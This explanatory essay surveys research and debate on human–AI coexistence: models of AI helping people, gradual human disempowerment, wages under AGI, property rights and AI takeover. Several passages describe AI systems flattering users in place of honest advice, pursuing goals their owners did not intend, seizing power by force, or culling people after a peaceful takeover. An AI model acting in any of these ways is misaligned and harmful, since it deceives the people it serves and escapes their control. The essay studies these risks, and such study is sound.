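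The model also has no limiting resource that people and AI share, such as land or electricity. When the two coexist, both can grow forever. The model therefore does not describe competitive exclusion, although competition for land or electricity could cause some of the harm. Estimating that harm would require the same competition coefficient for human survival that nobody can measure.

The model also assumes that the human population would grow without AI. In many rich countries, births are already too low for that. A population already shrinking on its own would need more help from AI to hold steady. The model measures coexistence only by population size, so a large human population with no say over its future would count as coexisting.

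### Do models inherit behaviour?

Lo and Zhao's argument holds only if each lineage passes on its tendency to help. Experiments show that a trait can pass from one AI model to the next, though it may fade. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of a small language model to prefer owls. Each copy then wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed everything except digits and punctuation, so no later model saw a word about owls, and used the sequences to train a fresh copy of the original model. They repeated this for ten generations. When asked to choose an animal, the original model never mentioned owls in 300 answers, while the models trained to prefer owls always did. Their successors mentioned owls 56 percent of the time after one generation and 21 percent after ten.

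After the first step, the trait faded by about 10 percent per generation. In the worked example with perfect targeting and 1 percent self-repair, a lineage with the best mix of behaviours has an advantage of only about 4 percent per cycle over one that never helps, so selection could not maintain the tendency to help if a tenth of the copies lost it in each cycle. But developers can directly train a new model to help, which should preserve the behaviour far better than training on sequences of numbers does.

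Vo and colleagues also found that a model can have a trait without showing it in its behavior. When they removed the usual standing instructions, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls, but their internal activity still carried traces of the preference. People who judge AI only by what it does could miss such a trait and so target less accurately.

Commercial models can inherit unintended habits too. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how successive models mentioned goblins more and more often. While training an optional "Nerdy" personality, the company had unknowingly rewarded metaphors about such creatures. The habit spread to answers given without that personality, and text written by the models then went into later training data. OpenAI withdrew the personality, removed the reward and filtered the data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so the company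 had to instruct it separately to avoid goblins. People can therefore train an inherited habit out of later models once they notice it, but this one was harmless and easy to spot.

AI systems might also change their behaviour by means other than inheritance. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026), a companion to Lo and Zhao's paper, compares three kinds of evolution. In the slowest, individuals only inherit their behaviour. Adaptation is faster if they also pass on what they learn, and fastest if they create several variants of themselves and keep the best, provided that learning works well enough. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models systems that design their own descendants. But the systems in that model cannot adjust their designs in response to what people do, and Lo and Zhao's argument relies on that feedback.

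Selection by inheritance alone changes AI behaviour slowly. Lo and Zhao simulated three AI populations that began with mostly helpful behaviour. Over the first human generation, the helpful share averaged at least 0.87 in all three, although selection would eventually reduce it to between 0.20 and 0.48. Getting close to those levels typically took between 12 and 45 human generations, or at least 300 years. Helpful behaviour today would therefore be weak evidence of helpful behaviour in the long run. But few of the model's settings are likely to stay the same for 300 years, and AI that redesigns itself could change much sooner.

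The insurance argument also assumes that copies in a lineage act independently, so some help while others do not. If they all do the same thing in each cycle, the lineage cannot spread its risk, and selection favours either full helping or none. In the worked example with perfect targeting and 1 percent self-repair, the helpful share then falls from 0.19 to zero. The assumption of independence matters now that companies run thousands of agents together on one task.

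### Numbers without data

Nobody has measured the quantities in the model. Lo and Zhao point out that there is no record of the kind of failure it describes, one that destroys every copy that people or AI do not restore. To see how much the result depends on the settings, they drew 400,000 random combinations of settings from ranges they considered illustrative. They assumed that AI could not repair itself and that exposure had no upper limit.

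| Change to the settings | Combinations with enough helping for people |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4% |
| More frequent failures | 11.9% |
| More accurate targeting | 10.4% |
| Cheaper helping | 20.1% |
| People need less help | 5.5% |
| All four together | 99.7% |
| Only a reward worth 20% of normal earnings | 36.4% |

These percentages depend on the ranges the researchers chose, so they are not the chances that people will survive. Comparing the rows is more useful. No single improvement is enough in most cases, but rewards in normal times help more than any other single change.

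### Chakraborty's model of mutual benefit

Chakraborty (2026), in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*, starts from the assumption that people and AI benefit each other and examines whether the relationship is stable. People supply AI with energy, data and maintenance, and AI supplies people with services. The model follows people's well-being, trust and social acceptance, along with AI's development. In simplified form, each of these quantities, x, changes like this:

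dx/dt = k − (q − u)x

Here k is outside support, q is the strength of everything that limits growth, including regulation, and u is the strength of mutual benefit. If q is greater than u, x settles at k/(q − u). With k = 1 and q = 2, raising u from 1 to 1.5 raises the final level from 1 to 2, so both sides gain from helping each other more. But if u exceeds q, growth causes more growth and x no longer settles. The full model adds another limit that stops growth from becoming infinite.

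Chakraborty proves that the whole system reaches the same balance from every starting point if the limits at their weakest are stronger than the mutual benefit at its strongest. Stronger governance makes this condition easier to meet, but this is nearly built into the model, because governance enters the equations as a limit on growth. Chakraborty also calls any point where the system comes to rest a "coexistence equilibrium", whether or not people are doing well there.

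Simulations with a simpler version of the model had more varied outcomes. With moderate governance, people and AI both reached high levels. Without governance, AI dominated and people did badly. With too much governance, AI did not dominate but developed too little to be of much use. Chakraborty also varied how developed AI and governance were at the start. Of the 1,225 combinations, 52.5 percent led to coexistence, 40.5 percent to domination by AI and 7 percent to a state in which neither side gained much. AI's starting level mattered most, and domination was more likely when it was high. These percentages depend on the chosen range of starting points, and Chakraborty describes the simulations as tests of the model's consistency, not measurements of real societies.

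Mutual benefit alone does not guarantee coexistence in either model, but the danger comes from different sources. Chakraborty's model assumes that AI keeps supplying benefits, and trouble comes from an imbalance between humans and AI. In Lo and Zhao's model, the help itself can disappear if lineages that don't help outgrow those that do. Regulation that only limits AI's growth might therefore be enough in Chakraborty's model, but in Lo and Zhao's, people would also have to keep making it worthwhile for AI to help them.

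## How could people lose influence if nobody takes it from them?

In Lo and Zhao's model, AI benefits from helping people mainly because it needs them for repairs. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about economies, states and cultures. These serve people partly because they cannot run without people, and AI could end that dependence even if every AI system follows its instructions.

### The argument step by step

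People influence the systems they live in on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also influence them by being necessary. A company has to treat its staff well enough that they stay, and an official can refuse to carry out an order. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate how much being necessary protects them, because no society has ever had to do without that protection.

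The next step in the argument is that AI takes over the roles that make people necessary. Earlier machines did particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved on to other tasks. AI may be better at those other tasks too. People would then also find it harder to exert influence deliberately, since a strike achieves little when the employer can manage without the strikers.

Competition makes it hard to avoid handing decisions to AI. A company that has people check every decision will be slower than one that doesn't, and governments face the same pressure from rival countries. The pressure can start before AI is good enough to do the work. If students expect AI to take over a profession, fewer of them train for it, and employers who would prefer people then have fewer to choose from.

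Finally, losing influence in one system can weaken people's position in the others. A company that saves money by replacing staff can spend some of it on lobbying against laws that protect jobs. The tobacco industry likewise spent money for decades to sway governments and public opinion. Attempts to restore people's influence in one system can also reduce it in another. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people depend on the government instead of employers, and the government no longer depends on their taxes.

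How widely the argument applies depends on how much competition harms those who hold back. Suppose two countries of equal size have AI-run economies that earn a return of 10 percent a year. One spends half of the return on its citizens, reinvests the rest and grows by 5 percent a year. The other spends a tenth and grows by 9 percent. After 50 years, the generous country has about 13 percent of their combined economy, but it is 11 times as rich as when it started. Like the slower depositor in Hardin's bank without a ceiling, it gets richer while its share shrinks. Its citizens suffer only if the larger country uses its size against them, or if both countries need something whose supply cannot grow, such as land.

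Researchers disagree about how strong this pressure is between states. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper with Kulveit, described the dispute in an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. At a conference he helped organise, one speaker argued that rivalry limits what states can spend on their citizens. Another participant answered with a model in which two rival powers keep spending heavily on welfare.

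### How each system could drift

In the economy, people could start to lose influence when a firm lets AI choose its suppliers and investments because AI does it faster. If rivals did the same, fewer people would earn wages. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the American economy, so most production now follows what households want. As households had less to spend, firms would earn more by supplying one another's AI operations, and production would shift from homes and food towards chips and power lines.

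Culture has so far depended on people to pass it on. An idea that ruined the people who held it tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful ideas could become. Duvenaud's extreme example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that he describes as rejecting violence and sex, though a crusade also helped to destroy them. AI systems can write, spread and read ideas, so an idea could survive without benefiting people.

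This has already happened on a small scale. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, occasionally hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of instructions could then make another company's model behave like Sydney. Kulveit and colleagues accept that Sydney did little harm but see it as an early case of a cultural pattern that spreads because machines reproduce it easily.

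People can also become so attached to an AI system that they campaign for it. When OpenAI tried to retire its model GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users protested that the company brought it back. Duvenaud concedes that these users did not lose influence, because they got what they wanted. He expects such attachments to matter more once people start demanding rights and resources for AI.

For states, the clearest example is the use of force. A government that relies on human soldiers and police cannot mistreat its people too badly, because the soldiers and police come from the same population and might refuse orders or join a revolt. AI forces would remove that risk. Protesters would also lose leverage. In 2022, Canadian truck drivers who opposed a vaccine rule parked their trucks in the capital and honked for weeks. Duvenaud points out that people who no longer drive trucks for a living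 cannot do this.

In each system, Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, relative disempowerment, and a worse one, absolute disempowerment:

| System | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People live well, but AI makes most decisions and most output goes to AI operations | People cannot afford land, energy or other necessities |
| Culture | Human art thrives in a small corner of a culture that AI mostly produces | Ideas that harm people spread among AI systems without human support |
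| State | Elections continue, but AI writes and applies most of the law | The state treats people as a risk to manage, and they can neither understand its rules nor resist them |

They compare relative disempowerment in culture to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever but whose cultures are marginal in the countries around them. The comparison fits the outcome but not how it happened, because settlers took much of the land by force.

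### Do states treat people well because they need them?

States that live on oil are the nearest existing example of states that can do without their citizens' work. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its money from a source like oil rather than from taxing its people. According to research that Kulveit and colleagues cite, citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics, and the government can use the oil money to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

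Duvenaud argues that Western states have treated people well for the past 200 or 300 years because they needed them, and because freedom and private property produced the most growth. He cites an account of eighteenth-century Prussia, where the elite did not want to educate ordinary people but did so because armies with muskets needed educated soldiers. If people have their freedoms because of military and economic competition, that competition could also lead states to withdraw them.

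"Life can only get so bad when you're needed", as Duvenaud puts it, but being needed doesn't guarantee good treatment. Slave owners needed their slaves, and North Korea needs its farmers and soldiers. Even the limit on how bad life can get has exceptions. The Khmer Rouge depended on Cambodians' farm work, yet about a fifth or more of the population died in less than four years under its rule. Something besides usefulness must explain why some states that need their people give them rights and others do not.

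Duvenaud himself raises Norway as a counterexample. It earns a great deal from oil but remains a democracy that shares the money widely. He contrasts it with Saudi Arabia, where many relatives of the ruling family hold comfortable jobs with little real work but risk losing them if they cause trouble. These relatives are well off but have little power, much as people would be under relative disempowerment.

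Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in the late 1960s, so the order of events may matter. A country that sets up arrangements for sharing AI income while its voters are still powerful has a better chance of keeping those arrangements than one that waits. But the Norwegian state has always needed people to teach children, treat patients and staff the police, and most Norwegian adults work and pay tax. Norway is therefore good evidence that a democracy can survive large oil revenues, but only weak evidence that it can survive when nobody's work is needed.

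Pensioners come closer to that situation. Most have stopped working, yet they keep their votes, and governments hesitate to cut their pensions. In an online discussion about cultural change, one of the paper's authors argued that old people mostly lose their influence well before they die, as they stop working and lose touch with the places where others make decisions, and expected the same to happen to almost everyone. Many old people do lose influence this way, but they keep their pensions, probably because they have allies. Workers expect to grow old themselves, and many would have to support their parents if the state did not.

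If AI did all the work, everyone would be in the pensioners' position. They would make up the whole electorate, but with no workers left, only the owners of AI could pay for them. Their incomes would depend on whether the people who controlled the AI systems still had to obey election results.

Duvenaud expects such elections to become bitter. If everyone lived on state payments, the only way to get ahead would be to demand a larger one, and people would have plenty of time to do so. A government under constant pressure from full-time activists might restrict protest to protect itself. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, noticed a tension in people losing political power because they had become so good at using it. Wiblin also doubted that rivalry between countries would be fierce enough to force governments to take away freedoms that most citizens wanted to keep.

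### Would obedient AI let this happen?

Tom Davidson, who also works on how people could use AI to stage coups, questioned the argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that most people could lose influence. But somebody would still own the AI systems and run the governments, and Davidson does not see why those people would lose out if their AI did what they wanted. He counts only dozens of such people in the leading companies and countries, few enough that they should be able to reach a deal. Each could also ask an honest AI adviser where events were heading.

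Davidson therefore thinks that in the convincing versions of the story, either AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its owners did not intend, or a small group of people ends up with power. He guesses that everybody losing power to well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely. He also argues that people could deal with a slow problem as it appeared, and that handing decisions to a competent AI that shares your aims can give you more control over what happens.

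In the same notes, Davidson tried to make the best case for the argument. In this version, customers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop selling AI that tells unwelcome truths. Eventually the companies' own staff and governments have no honest adviser to warn them. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still much less worrying than AI that seeks power or people who use AI to seize it.

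In the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit replied by asking whom the AI would obey. If a government's AI obeys a president personally, the country becomes a dictatorship. If it serves the government as an institution, the officials nominally in charge may end up approving whatever it proposes. British monarchs once decided what to tax and how to spend the money. The tax authority still works in the King's name, but he no longer has a say. Davidson asked why officials would not see this coming and change the AI's goals.

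Another commenter pointed out that kings, the best-known precedent for rulers becoming figureheads, did not lose their power peacefully. Charles I of England tried to rule against Parliament and was beheaded, James II was overthrown, and later British kings gave up their remaining powers after seeing Louis XVI of France overthrown and executed. The commenters did find that part of the change was peaceful, because the wittiest writers of the time, who were mostly commoners, persuaded some aristocrats that the people should have more power. AI systems that produce the most engaging culture might persuade people in a similar way.

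Another co-author answered that leaders may knowingly give up the distant future. A leader might accept a hundred years of wealth and power in return for letting AI take over afterwards, and others would then have to make similar deals to keep up. Good advice might not help either, since political leaders today often appoint bad advisers and listen to them.

Both sides accept that most people could lose their influence without anyone setting out to take it. They disagree mainly about what would happen to a small elite, and it may make little difference to the majority whether a few dozen people end up in charge or nobody does.

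### Would people let it happen?

Most people also have ways to resist. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that the gradual scenarios leave these out and include only feedback loops that make the danger worse. In the past, people who felt threatened by a technology have interpreted what was happening to them, organised and fought back.

Beliefs about AI can matter as much as what AI does. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails, even if it was sound. Similarly, the expectation that AI will take jobs could start a political movement before many jobs are lost. Jedlička calls it a "social singularity" when such reactions become strong enough to redirect AI development.

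The critique lists several other processes that could send events in different directions:

- **Rival movements.** People whose incomes depend on AI may defend it against those it has pushed out of work.
- **Early choices that stick.** A British law of 1846 settled which railway gauge the country would use, and early decisions about AI may be just as hard to reverse.
- **Differences between countries.** The European Union, China and the United States regulate AI differently, so people may lose influence in one place and keep it in another.
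- **Attachment and defiance.** Some people will grow fond of AI companions, while others will resent systems that limit their freedom.

Whether losses spread from one system to another depends on how strongly people react. Suppose that losing one unit of influence over the economy also weakens people in politics, and that this costs them another g units of influence over the economy. If the pattern repeats, the total loss is:

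1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g)

If g is 0.5, the total loss is eventually twice the first loss, and if g is 0.9, it is ten times the first loss. If g is 1 or more, the loss keeps growing until people have no influence left. But if people respond to the first loss by winning new protections, g can be negative. At −0.5, the total loss is only two-thirds of the first loss. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to think that g is positive, but nobody has measured it. Davidson raised the same problem when he asked why three systems that serve people fairly well today would not help keep one another that way.

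The historical revolts did not stop the machines. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička acknowledges that such revolts often had little lasting effect, but expects today's workers to be better placed to organise because many are highly skilled. American screenwriters, for example, went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on the use of AI.

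The strike put pressure on the studios because they needed scripts. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice the danger and unite against it. They answer that AI could give states far more influence over culture and behaviour, making it harder for people to organise, and that AI-run security forces could shut down protests before they had any effect. Resistance is therefore most likely to work early, while employers and governments still need people. Jedlička accepts that the gradual scenario could hold for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out, and that a failed revolt could strengthen the order it was meant to overthrow. If this critique is right, people are less likely to lose all their influence, but the process is also less likely to be peaceful.

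### From lost influence to lost lives

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that disempowerment "could plausibly lead to human extinction", because it would be worldwide and permanent and people need substantial resources to live well. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat the step from disempowerment to extinction as a separate claim that needs its own evidence. They distinguish extinction from an irreversible collapse of civilization and from permanent disempowerment.

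Permanent disempowerment is hard to establish. Sienicki and Sienicki define it as people losing both their influence over the future and every realistic way of getting it back. Handing decisions to AI does not meet this definition if people can still replace the AI or change its goals. Extinction is even harder to establish. Humans live in scattered places and some depend much less than others on modern infrastructure, so anyone arguing that extinction would follow has to explain why no group would survive.

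Duvenaud suggests that people without influence might at first live in luxury while the machine economy grows around them. After that economy had doubled enough times, something basic such as land or energy would run short. A family on an acre of land would then be using space and sunlight that could support millions of digital minds, and others might come to see this as a selfish waste. The family could lose its land through something as ordinary as a property tax.

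Davidson replies that keeping everyone alive would be extremely cheap. If the economy doubled ten times, today's world output would be about 0.1 percent of it. This is reassuring for anything the larger economy can produce more of, but less so for farmland, whose price could rise as fast as the economy grows.

People might protect themselves by agreeing in advance to keep part of the Earth. Wiblin thinks this is likely because space offers AI far more room than the Earth. Duvenaud asks who could make such a promise, and compares people to monkeys in a jungle beside a growing city. A single government could decide to protect the jungle, but if the city grows one house at a time, each new neighbour has a reason to take a little more of it.

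Lost influence could also reduce the population without anyone taking land or food. Wiblin points out that a government supporting people who produce nothing would probably have to limit how many children they have. Such limits would take a very long time to cause extinction. If women had 1.4 children on average, each generation would be about a third smaller than the last, and 8 billion people would fall to about 8,000 in roughly a thousand years. The limits would have to stay in force all that time, even though the reason for them would disappear as the population shrank.

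Duvenaud puts the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70 to 80 percent, by which he means the loss of almost everything he values, though not necessarily everyone's death. He thinks it most likely that people will gradually lose their hold on the state and the army, and that a coup or a sudden takeover by AI will interrupt this process before it is complete. In that case, people would lose influence peacefully at first, but they would then be unable to defend themselves against the coup or takeover.

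## Would trade and ownership protect people?

The strongest economic objection to comparing AI with a rival species is that people can trade with the owners of AI systems, and perhaps one day with the systems themselves. David Ricardo showed in 1817 that someone who is worse at every kind of work can still gain by trading with someone who is better. The competition equations have no term for trade. Red and grey squirrels cannot exchange pine cones for acorns, and Gause's single-celled animals could not divide up the work of finding bacteria.

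### Work for people when AI is better at everything

Suppose an AI system can produce 10 designs or 10 meals in an hour, while a person can produce 1 design or 5 meals. The AI system is better at both, but it gives up a whole design for every meal it cooks, while the person gives up only a fifth of a design. Economists say the person has a comparative advantage in cooking.

If a meal trades for half a design, the person can cook five meals in an hour, keep one and trade the other four for two designs. Without trade, a person who cooked one meal would have time to make only 0.8 of a design in the same hour. The AI system's owner also gains, because the owner gives up two designs for the four meals instead of the four designs the AI system could have made in the time it would take to cook them.

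The owner buys meals only because the AI system's time is scarce. But companies can run more copies whenever they can pay for the computing power, which limits wages. Suppose an hour of the AI system costs $1. It cooks five meals in half an hour, so it does a person's hour of cooking for $0.50. It produces one design in six minutes, so it does a person's hour of designing for $0.10. An employer who paid a cook $0.60 an hour could save $0.10 an hour by switching to AI, so the wage for cooking cannot stay above $0.50.

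The person still has a comparative advantage in cooking and still has work, but earns $20 for a 40-hour week. Barnett (2025) points out in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for the research organisation Epoch AI, that comparative advantage guarantees that both sides gain from trade, but not that a worker's wage will buy enough food.

The ceiling depends on the market price of computing power, so it stays higher while chips are scarce. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page estimated in October 2026 that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million of the most advanced agents at once. Working around the clock, those agents would supply as many hours as about 140 to 720 million full-time workers, compared with a world workforce of more than 3 billion. But efficient open models could run in much larger numbers. Epoch AI also found that the cost of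 a given level of AI performance on tests of maths, science and games of skill has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a ceiling of $0.50 would drop below 4 cents within a year. Cooking also needs a robot, though, and the robot's price will probably fall more slowly.

The ceiling does not apply to jobs where customers insist on a human. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. They find that enough such jobs could keep wages growing even when machines could do all the work. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, doubts that the preference for humans would survive a large enough difference in quality. Few parents, for example, would refuse a much better diagnosis for a sick child because it came from a machine.

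### Could wages rise anyway?

Restrepo, an economist at Yale, models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do all economically valuable work if it has enough computing power. The model separates bottleneck work, which must increase for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Bottleneck work includes producing energy or food, while supplementary work might include live performance and crafts.

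Because computing power keeps growing and the number of people does not, AI moves into all the bottleneck work, even though Ricardo's principle seems to suggest leaving some of it to people. If AI designed houses and only people built them, the economy would soon have a thousand times as many designs and hardly any more houses. People may go on doing bottleneck work alongside AI. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human, but it pays less than the cost of the computing power that would replace it, since otherwise firms would automate it.

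Let H be the computing power that it would take to replace all human work, and Q the computing power that the economy has. In Restrepo's model, the share of national income that goes to workers eventually cannot exceed:

H / (Q + H)

Workers get at most half of the income if Q equals H, and at most 1 percent if Q is 99 times H. Restrepo cites estimates that all the world's computers perform about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. With 8 billion people, Q would have to double about 16 to 23 times to equal H, or fewer times if AI can do a person's work with less computing power than a brain uses.

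A shrinking share does not have to mean a lower wage. Restrepo argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AI. If some of them moved to a zone without AI and produced everything in the old way, they would earn their old wages. In a competitive market nobody can raise total output by moving workers around, so these workers must already earn at least that much in the AI economy. The cook's wage fits this argument. At $1 an hour, AI cooks ten meals for $0.10 each, so a wage of $0.50 still buys the five meals the cook could have made alone. Or it buys five designs, where the cook could have produced only one.

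But meals need ingredients, which take land to produce. If the ingredients for a meal cost $1, an hour's wage buys half a meal. Restrepo accepts that the argument fails when production depends on scarce resources other than computing power and labour, because the zone without AI would have to outbid the AI economy for them. He answers that AI would help to expand the supply of land and energy, and that even if it did not, wages and rents together would still rise, and "we own these other factors just as we own labor". Humanity as a whole does own them, but a tenant does not own the land they rent.

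Korinek and Suh reach a gloomier result for wages. They rank tasks by how much computing power it takes to automate them. As computers improve, machines take over more tasks, which pushes wages down. Businesses also accumulate capital, which pushes wages up because people use it in the remaining tasks. Whether wages rise or fall depends on which process is faster.

| Scenario | How automation proceeds | What happens to wages |
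|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Never complete, because some tasks are always too hard | They keep rising |
| Baseline AGI | Complete within 20 years | They collapse as full automation approaches |
| Aggressive AGI | Complete within 5 years | They collapse sooner |
| Burst of automation | Many tasks at once, with a long tail of hard ones left over | They collapse, then recover as capital accumulates |

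The two models differ partly in where they start. Restrepo compares the AI economy with one that had no computing power. In Korinek and Suh's model, people already work with machines before full automation, and wages depend on those machines being plentiful. Automation raises what owners can earn by using the machines elsewhere, so workers in a zone without AI would have to pay more to use them.

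These models describe the long run, while Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* looks only as far as 2030. In its most extreme scenario, compared with what would have happened without AI, the economy is 32 percent larger, wages for cognitive work are 11.5 percent lower, and other wages grow faster.

### When land runs short

Barnett uses a standard formula for an economy's output, Y, which he extends to include land:

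Y = A Lᵃ Kᵇ Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1

Here A is the level of technology, L is labour (human and AI together), K is capital and W is land. In a competitive market, the wage is aY/L and the rent on a unit of land is cY/W.

Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1, and AI multiplies both labour and capital by 1,000 while land and technology stay the same. Output and the rent on each acre then rise about 500-fold, while the wage falls by about half. An acre that once cost a day's pay to rent now costs 1,000 days' pay, which matters a great deal to anyone who has to buy food. If only labour had grown, because companies could copy AI faster than they could build factories and railways, the wage would have fallen by about 94 percent.

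Better technology can make up for this. In the example where capital grows too, A would have to double to restore the old wage, though that wage would rent less land than before. Barnett thinks technology may keep wages up for many years, as it has since the Industrial Revolution, but not forever. Productivity growth of only 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per worker by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

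Before the Industrial Revolution, wages could not stay below what a person needed to live on, because workers starved and the resulting shortage of labor pushed wages back up. In an economy full of AI workers, the lower limit on wages is the cost of the energy an AI worker uses, which may be less than a human needs to live on. Similarly, under Tilman's R* rule, when two species compete for one resource, the species that can persist on less of it displaces the other. Barnett guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence by 2045 and a 2 in 3 chance by 2125. The formula shows how this could happen, but the odds do not come from it.

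### Horses after the tractor

In 1983 the economist Wassily Leontief predicted that technology would displace human workers as it had displaced horses, a comparison Brynjolfsson and McAfee discuss in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?* (2015). For a long time, new technology did horses no harm. The number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, even as railways replaced stagecoaches. The number on farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918, according to *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001), and had fallen below 3.4 million by 1958, according to *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959).

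Farm horses competed with people for cropland and lost. A grown farm horse ate the crops from about three acres a year. A farmer with a tractor could use those acres to grow food for people instead. American farmers used about 93 million acres of cropland to feed horses and mules in 1915, but only 5 million in 1960.

Horses still had a comparative advantage in some jobs. In 1956 farmers used them mainly for light work such as planting and cultivating. But about two-thirds of the farms that worked their horses or mules did so fewer than ten days a year, which was too little to pay for three acres of feed.

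Owners could reduce the number of horses without killing them. In 1940, for every drop of 100 in the number of horses and mules on farms, inspected slaughterhouses killed only 6 for pet food and other animal feed. In 1956 they killed 49. In the earlier years, many owners probably just stopped breeding replacements.

The comparison with horses fails on ownership and politics. Horses did not own the land that fed them and could not vote to reserve some of it for themselves. Brynjolfsson and McAfee point out that people can own land and vote, and can also revolt. They give the example of Alaska, where voters chose two to one to create a fund that saves part of the state's oil revenue. The fund now pays almost every resident a yearly dividend, which was $1,884 in 2014, or about $5 a day.

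Horses did not disappear either. Olmstead and Rhode cite a count of 5.3 million horses and related animals in the United States in 1999. Most Americans who keep horses today do so for pleasure, so the animals depend on their owners' goodwill, much as Butler expected people to depend on the goodwill of machines.

### Living on property

Barnett does not expect people to starve when wages collapse, because wages are not the only kind of income. In a January 2025 forum discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, he compared people in an AI economy to retirees, who live on savings, investments and pensions. People who could no longer sell their labour could still own land and businesses, and could use what these produced to trade with AI.

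Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) develop this case in *Life after work*, an essay for Mechanize, a company that wants to bring about full automation as soon as possible. They compare humanity to the citizens of Qatar, who make up about 6 percent of the country's workforce and live very well while migrants do most of the work. They calculate that if full automation made the American economy ten times larger and tax revenue rose in proportion, the government could pay every adult a pension of more than $150,000 a year.

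Qatar's wealth comes largely from natural gas, and its citizens control the police, the courts and the army. Migrants cannot vote themselves a larger share of that wealth. The comparison therefore assumes that people would keep control of the state, which is the point in dispute.

Ownership is also very uneven. Brynjolfsson and McAfee quote the economist Thomas Piketty, who found that the poorer half of every known society has owned almost nothing, generally little more than 5 percent of the wealth. Someone who needs $20,000 a year from investments that return 5 percent must own $400,000 of them. Barnett and colleagues admit that people without capital might "perhaps even starve", but consider this risk small in rich democracies because they already redistribute a great deal. Most of the world's people live elsewhere, in countries that may own little of the AI economy and have little to tax.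 Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource and sharing the income from it, but a country can do this only with computing power it owns or can tax.

### Is a peaceful decline bad?

Even if people kept their property, they would own a shrinking share of a growing economy. Barnett argues that this need not be bad. He gives the example of aristocrats, who lost influence during the Industrial Revolution, though many went on living well and most other people became better off. He adds that AI systems may deserve moral consideration. If so, a future in which they flourish and people own relatively little could still be good.

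The example fits Britain better than France or Russia, where revolutionaries seized aristocrats' land and killed many of the owners. British aristocrats could also join the groups replacing them. A lord's son could go into banking, and his daughter could marry an industrialist. People could do something similar only if they could merge with AI.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who debated the question with Barnett in 2024, agreed that a future run largely by AI could be desirable. But he worried that after a peaceful takeover, AI systems might decide that people were using too many resources, reduce their rights by legal means, and then cull them to a small population in "something resembling a nature reserve". He also argued that people are responsible for what kind of AI they create, much as they would be responsible for how they raised children they knew would one day run the world.

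### Who would enforce ownership?

A deed to a field is worth something only if somebody will remove trespassers. Ian Turner, another participant in the January 2025 discussion, asked what it would mean for AI systems to act lawfully if people had also lost control of the law and the use of force.

Barnett answered that the rest of society could already easily kill any one person and take their possessions, yet most people do not live in fear of this because the law protects them.

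Turner then asked how such laws could bind AI systems far more intelligent than people. He suggested that chimpanzees could not have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their forests.

The law protects individuals today because the people who enforce it also benefit from it. A judge who let mobs seize houses could lose their own. AI systems that owned things and traded with one another might have a similar reason to respect human property, since they would need secure ownership and seizing people's land might make every other title less safe. But enforcers can protect their own group's property without protecting another's. Nineteenth-century American courts upheld settlers' titles while giving Indigenous peoples much weaker rights to the same land. Governments that no longer needed people's work or taxes would also have less reason to protect what people own.

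Even perfect enforcement would not keep people's share from shrinking. Turner expected AI systems to manage capital better than people and eventually to own all of it. People could earn the same returns by letting AI manage their investments, but they would still have to live on part of those returns. Suppose both groups earn 8 percent a year, and AI systems reinvest all of it while people spend 3 percentage points and reinvest the other 5. If people start with 99 percent of all capital, they own only half of it after about 163 years. By then they are also more than 2,000 times as rich as at the start, though not necessarily able to buy more land. This assumes that the law lets AI systems own property. It does not today, and people could decline to change that.

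### Trade, violence and the Neanderthals

In July 2024, in a debate in the comments on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (Carlsmith, 2024), Barnett had responded to a different worry, that powerful AI systems would seize the world by force. Barnett argued that war is expensive and risky, and that an AI system with unusual goals could usually get more through trade, by selling its services and buying what it wanted. Barnett also argued that other AI systems would resist an attempted takeover, and that any war would probably be between alliances that each included both people and AI.

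Erich Grunewald replied that, by the same reasoning, the Neanderthals should have survived. Violence was dangerous for modern humans too, trade would have been safer, and modern humans had no common leader and often fought one another. The Neanderthals died out anyway, and Grunewald thought modern humans were largely responsible.

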